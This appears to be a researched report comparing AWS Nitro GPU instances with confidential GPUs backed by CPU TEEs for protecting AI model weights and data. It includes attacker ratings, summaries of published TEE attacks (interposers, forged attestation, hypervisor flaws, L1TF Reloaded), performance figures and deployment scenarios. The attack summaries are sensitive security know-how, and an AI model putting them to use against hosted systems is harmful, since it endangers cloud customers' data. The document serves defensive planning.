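A customer can rent a plain Nitro GPU instance from AWS, rent one and attest it, or rent a confidential GPU paired with a CPU TEE from a cloud such as Azure. The table rates how well each option protects a model and its data from six attackers. "Strong" means there is no publicly known way to get the data from an up-to-date server. "Partial" means there is one, but it takes unusual access or skill. "Weak" means little besides incentives, contracts or guards stops the attacker.

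| Attacker | Plain Nitro GPU instance | Attested Nitro GPU instance | Confidential GPU with a CPU TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| A rogue operator | Strong | Strong | Strong, apart from side channels |
| The cloud company | Weak | Weak | Partial |
| A customer administrator | None | Strong, if the image locks them out | Strong, if the image locks them out |
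| A person with physical access | Weak | Weak | Partial |
| The chipmaker | Weak | Weak | Weak |

On EC2, the hypervisor keeps tenants apart, and the best public attempt to bypass it obtained no customer data. Attestation doesn't help against another tenant because it describes the customer's own software. On a confidential GPU server, a tenant who broke through the hypervisor would still have to defeat the CPU's protection.

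A rogue AWS operator has no command for reading customer memory, according to the design that NCC Group reviewed. The rating assumes that AWS hasn't since added a command for its GPU servers that exposes this memory by mistake. A TEE is designed to protect memory even if the operator has taken over the hypervisor, though some side channels remain open to an attacker in that position.

AWS can sign and install a hypervisor that copies memory, and attestation wouldn't reveal the copying. A cloud company that rents out confidential GPUs would also have to defeat the chips' protections to copy memory. But it owns the building, so it can give someone unsupervised physical access to the server.

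A customer's own administrator can access everything on a plain instance. Confidential mode alone doesn't change that, because a TEE protects the virtual machine from the host, not from someone who can log in to it. On either platform, the customer has to build a locked image and attest it to keep the administrator out.

Data crosses the PCIe connection on a Nitro server in plaintext, so protecting it from someone with physical access depends on the data center's guards and locks. Confidential GPUs encrypt that connection, but they also rely on the CPU's trusted execution environment, which researchers have shown that an attacker with physical access can defeat using cheap equipment.

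Every option requires some trust in the chipmaker, because its chips process the data in plaintext. A dishonest chipmaker would still need a way to get that data out of the data center. Confidential GPUs depend on chipmakers a little more than Nitro does, because the chipmakers' keys also sign the attestation. On a server with AWS's own Graviton and Trainium chips, AWS is both the chipmaker and the cloud provider.

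### Physical attacks on TEEs

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on the CPU TEEs that confidential GPUs rely on: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

These attacks work because server processors encrypt memory deterministically. Under the same key, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who watches the memory traffic can therefore recognize a repeated value without decrypting it, and gradually match ciphertexts to their contents. Intel's older TEE for personal computers varied the encryption on every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic.

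WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, and Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, put the interposers' cost at $50 to $1,000. WireTap reads the encrypted traffic. Battering RAM makes two addresses point to the same memory location, so the attacker can access protected data through the wrong address. KU Leuven says its team needed only limited physical access to the motherboard.

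TEE.fail matters more for AI because it works on DDR5, the memory in newer servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their equipment for under $1,000, although earlier work had estimated that such a setup would cost about $170,000. The attacker also has to control the host's operating system to place the secret on the memory module being monitored.

With this access, they extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine whose official status was fully up to date, which let them sign false reports for any computer. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another machine as their own, and ran a language model application that appeared to pass every check but had no TEE protection.

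A stolen key can therefore harm customers who have never used the tampered server. Suppose a company releases its model weights to any machine with a valid Intel report. A thief could buy one server, extract its key at home, and receive the weights on an ordinary computer. The company can reduce this risk by accepting reports only from processors known to be in a particular cloud's data centers. Chuang and colleagues say that several TEE services are adopting such checks.

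Intel and AMD don't plan to fix the problem on current processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that these physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also calls them out of scope and says AMD plans no mitigations. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer for the technique behind Battering RAM. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that a microcode update can't change the encryption engine.

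None of this makes Nitro better at resisting someone with tools and physical access to the server. Its default memory encryption wasn't built to withstand a determined physical attacker, who could instead try to tap the unencrypted PCIe connection on a GPU server.

Nitro does have the advantage, however, that AWS doesn't sell Nitro servers on the open market, so a thief has far less opportunity to take one apart. A key stolen from an Intel server also can't sign a Nitro attestation document. TEE.fail advises TEE users to make sure they trust their cloud provider. A confidential GPU from an unknown company in an unknown building could easily be less safe than a plain Nitro instance.

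### Attacks by a malicious host

Software attacks are a more serious failure for TEEs, because TEEs are mainly meant to keep out a malicious host. Tom's Hardware reported that an attack called Fabricked gave a malicious cloud host full read and write access to virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. The attack interferes with how the processor routes memory traffic during startup. It can also forge attestation reports, needs no physical access and succeeded every time in the researchers' tests.

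Another flaw let a malicious hypervisor corrupt a protected virtual machine's stack pointer, which tracks where a program keeps its temporary data in memory. AMD has released mitigations, according to its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*. Fixes like this normally raise the firmware version in the attestation report, so a customer can refuse to send secrets to a server that hasn't installed them.

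That safeguard can fail on EPYC Milan, the first AMD generation with SEV-SNP. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret from which a Milan chip derives its attestation keys. The attacker needs control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, but not physical access. With the secret, they can forge an attestation report showing any firmware version, including the latest.

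AMD replied that it saw no need to act, since the attack chain begins with a vulnerability it had already disclosed. This isn't very reassuring for Milan customers, because the flawed startup code is in read-only memory and AMD can't replace it on existing chips.

Side channels are a lesser problem, but they also affect Intel. The TDXRay toolkit lets the host trace which parts of memory an Intel TDX virtual machine uses. In a document also titled *TDXRay*, AMD classes such leaks on its own processors as known and out of scope, and advises developers to write code whose timing doesn't depend on secrets. A similar toolkit, SNPeek, works on AMD servers, and AMD's document of the same name points to protections in its newer Zen 5 processors.

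An attacker on SEV-SNP has to find a flaw, but someone who controls the hypervisor beneath a plain Nitro instance doesn't, so this list doesn't show that Nitro is safer against a malicious host. The lack of similar papers about Nitro is only weak evidence in its favor, because researchers can buy an AMD server and experiment on it for months, which they can't do with Nitro.

### A processor leak tested on EC2

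L1TF Reloaded is the best public test of the isolation between tenants on EC2. The researchers rented virtual machines through ordinary customer accounts, with permission from AWS and Google but no inside information. They used servers reserved for them so that no real customer's data was at risk. Both companies confirmed that their shared servers run the same hardware and software.

In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues took an average of 15 hours to steal a web server's private key from another virtual machine on Google Cloud. On AWS, where the hypervisor keeps customer data unmapped, they only managed to read parts of the host's memory and discover which other virtual machines were running there.

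The AWS defense was good but incomplete. In *L1TF Reloaded*, Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues (2025) found that the host's record of a victim's virtual machine was still readable through a different region of memory. They urged AWS to publish the details of its defense, since customers' security depends on them. They also noted that reading host memory could help an attacker exploit another flaw.

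Neither company noticed the attacks, which ran on their clouds for weeks. A customer therefore shouldn't assume that AWS would detect a successful attack of this kind.

AWS and Google have patched the specific weakness in the hypervisor. Saidi wrote in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that Nitro customers' data was not at risk and that customers didn't need to do anything. Google paid the researchers more than $150,000. CyberScoop reported that Amazon had sponsored part of the research.

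The flaw affects older Intel processors, up to the Coffee Lake generation. It doesn't affect the much newer Emerald Rapids processors in the P6-B200, so the result is better evidence about AWS's general approach than about any current GPU server.

### SEV-SNP on EC2

AWS also sells one hardware TEE, AMD SEV-SNP. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) lists SEV-SNP on all three major clouds, but Intel TDX only on Azure and Google Cloud.

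On EC2, SEV-SNP works on the M6a, C6a and R6a families, up to the m6a.8xlarge, c6a.16xlarge and r6a.4xlarge. Each of these has 128 GiB of memory. There are two ways to buy it, according to AWS:

- **On shared servers**, in Ohio and Ireland only, for an extra 10% of the standard hourly price.
- **On a Dedicated Host**, a physical server reserved for one customer, in any commercial region and at no extra charge beyond the price of the host.

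Customers have to turn on AMD SEV-SNP when they launch an EC2 instance and can't turn it off later. They can't combine it with hibernation or Nitro Enclaves. On shared servers, AWS gives 14 days' notice of maintenance, and the customer then has to stop or restart the instance to move it to another host.

The main difference from the default memory encryption on AMD servers is that each instance has its own key instead of one shared across the server, according to AWS. A hypervisor that read the instance's private memory should get only ciphertext. The processor also keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page, to stop the hypervisor from swapping or altering pages.

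SEV-SNP also gives an EC2 customer a report that traces back to AMD instead of AWS. Shen and Qin's attack on Milan processors makes this report less useful to customers who don't trust AWS, because all three instance families use those processors. Nobody has publicly shown the attack on an EC2 server, and the Nitro Security Chip should stop other tenants from replacing the firmware. But AWS itself can replace it, so SEV-SNP on EC2 is least dependable against the one attacker it was supposed to add protection against.

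SEV-SNP wouldn't protect a GPU even if AWS offered it on a GPU instance. The weights and prompts would have to travel to an ordinary GPU in plaintext, through shared memory that the hypervisor can read. A customer also needs NVIDIA's confidential mode to encrypt them on the way.

SEV-SNP is still an option for parts of an AI service that run on a CPU, such as searching confidential documents. An SEV-SNP instance could also run a small language model at roughly the speed of the enclave examples above.

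### Speed, GPU limits and setup

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports the best recent measurements of confidential GPUs. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on one server with eight B200 GPUs, with Intel TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode either both on or both off. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low overhead figures, but they also published the unfavorable results.

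| Workload | Loss of speed in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs, tuned software | About 3% |
| 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, standard software | 34% to 39% |
| 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU, patched software | Usually about 1% or less |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

The large differences come mostly from the way the CPU gives the GPU its instructions. Each instruction took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one test with vLLM, a popular program for running language models, the CPU sent about 185 instructions for every step of text generation:

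185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

The step took 4.5 milliseconds without confidential mode. Confidential mode made it about 50% longer, so the GPU generated a third less text in the same time. CUDA graphs, which can record many instructions and send them as one, cut the extra time per step from 141% to 4% in a simplified test.

Encrypting the NVLink traffic between GPUs adds a separate delay that better software can't entirely remove. The delay depends on how much time the GPUs spend exchanging data. With 1,024-token prompts, the performance loss was about 14% for 256-token answers but about 1% for 2,048-token answers. A service that classifies documents in a few words should therefore lose more performance than one that writes reports.

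A company that spends $3 million a year on GPUs would need about $93,000 of extra capacity to make up a 3% loss in throughput, and $1.6 million to make up a 35% loss. The size of the loss depends mainly on software settings, so the company should test its own model before choosing.

Confidential mode also slows model loading. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 to 10 gigabytes per second in different tests, compared with about 52 without confidential mode. At those speeds, a 160-gigabyte model would take 16 to 46 seconds to reach the GPU instead of 3. They didn't measure startup, attestation or traffic between servers, so a company can't use their results to estimate how much confidential mode would slow a model spread over several machines.

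Confidential computing also restricts how many GPUs a virtual machine can have. In its reference design for confidential containers, NVIDIA requires all the GPUs on a server to be in confidential mode and assigned to one virtual machine. A customer who needs two GPUs might have to rent eight, unless the provider has smaller servers. Using several H100s or H200s together requires a mode called Protected PCIe. NVIDIA lists only single-GPU support for the RTX Pro 6000.

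A plain Nitro instance avoids all of these drawbacks. AWS is right that customers don't have to change their code to use it, but a confidential virtual machine also runs ordinary software, although the software may need patches to run fast. With a confidential virtual machine, the customer also has to check evidence from both the CPU and the GPU. Tuning is harder too, because NVIDIA disables its detailed profiling tools in confidential mode, where they could leak data.

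Keeping out the customer's own administrators takes much the same work on both platforms.

### A hospital running an open-weight model

Suppose a hospital downloads a public model to summarize patient records. The weights are already public, so only the records and summaries need protection.

The attacker who matters most in this choice is a rogue operator at the cloud company. The hospital's administrators can usually reach the same records through its other systems, so locking them out of the GPU server would achieve little. The cloud company itself has little to gain from copying the records and a lot to lose.

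A plain Nitro GPU instance is a reasonable choice for the hospital. It should pick a recent server with memory encryption, encrypt its storage, and terminate its users' encrypted connections inside the instance. It should also work on securing its own passwords and logs, which are a more likely source of a leak than AWS's hypervisor.

If the model will handle records that the hospital's administrators aren't normally allowed to see, such as psychiatric notes, the hospital should use an attested instance. It would need a confidential GPU from another cloud if its regulator requires a hardware TEE that excludes the provider. Evidence that an AWS maintenance command can return data from GPU memory would also be a good reason to reconsider Nitro.

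### A developer with secret weights

Suppose a developer has spent $100 million on a model and wants to serve it from rented GPUs in its own cloud account. Its choice between Nitro and confidential GPUs depends mainly on the threat from the cloud company, or from someone powerful enough to work through it. Such an attack is unlikely, but the loss would be enormous, and the standard AWS contract would cover almost none of it.

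The developer should choose confidential GPUs from a large, established cloud. If it spends $3 million a year on GPUs, a 3% slowdown costs about $90,000, which is worth paying because the cloud company would then have to attack the hardware to get the weights, rather than just install new software. The developer should avoid Milan processors, require current firmware, and release the weights only to processors that it knows belong to that cloud. Otherwise an attacker could obtain the weights with a forged attestation report like the ones in TEE.fail.

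This recommendation depends on the developer's tests. An attested Nitro instance becomes more attractive if confidential mode cuts output by a third even after tuning, or if the model needs many servers and the connections between them are too slow. It would also become more attractive if someone other than AWS could confirm which hypervisor is running. A new software attack that defeats Intel TDX and can't be patched would remove most of the reason to leave AWS.

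For a less valuable model that runs in a client's account, the client's administrators are the more likely thieves. An attested Nitro instance protects against them about as well as a confidential GPU does, with no loss of speed.

### A public body that won't take the provider's word

A government agency wants to analyze confidential files and has decided that a promise from its cloud provider isn't enough. The attacker that determines the agency's choice is again the provider, whether it acts voluntarily or under a legal order.

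This rules out both kinds of Nitro instance, because AWS writes the hypervisor and signs the evidence about it. A confidential GPU in the provider's own data center is better, but the agency would still rely on the provider to keep people with interposers away from the server.

The agency should therefore separate control of the software from control of the building. It could put confidential GPU servers in a government data center and let an outside company manage them remotely. The company would control the hypervisor, but only the agency's guards could touch the memory modules, and they wouldn't control the host. The agency should check the attestation itself, against a list of its own processors. This costs more than renting from a public cloud and requires staff who can run it, so it makes sense only for the most sensitive files.

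A new generation of processors could make the separate building unnecessary if their memory encryption changed with every write and outside researchers had tried and failed to break them with interposers. AWS could also become an option if it offered confidential GPUs on such processors.
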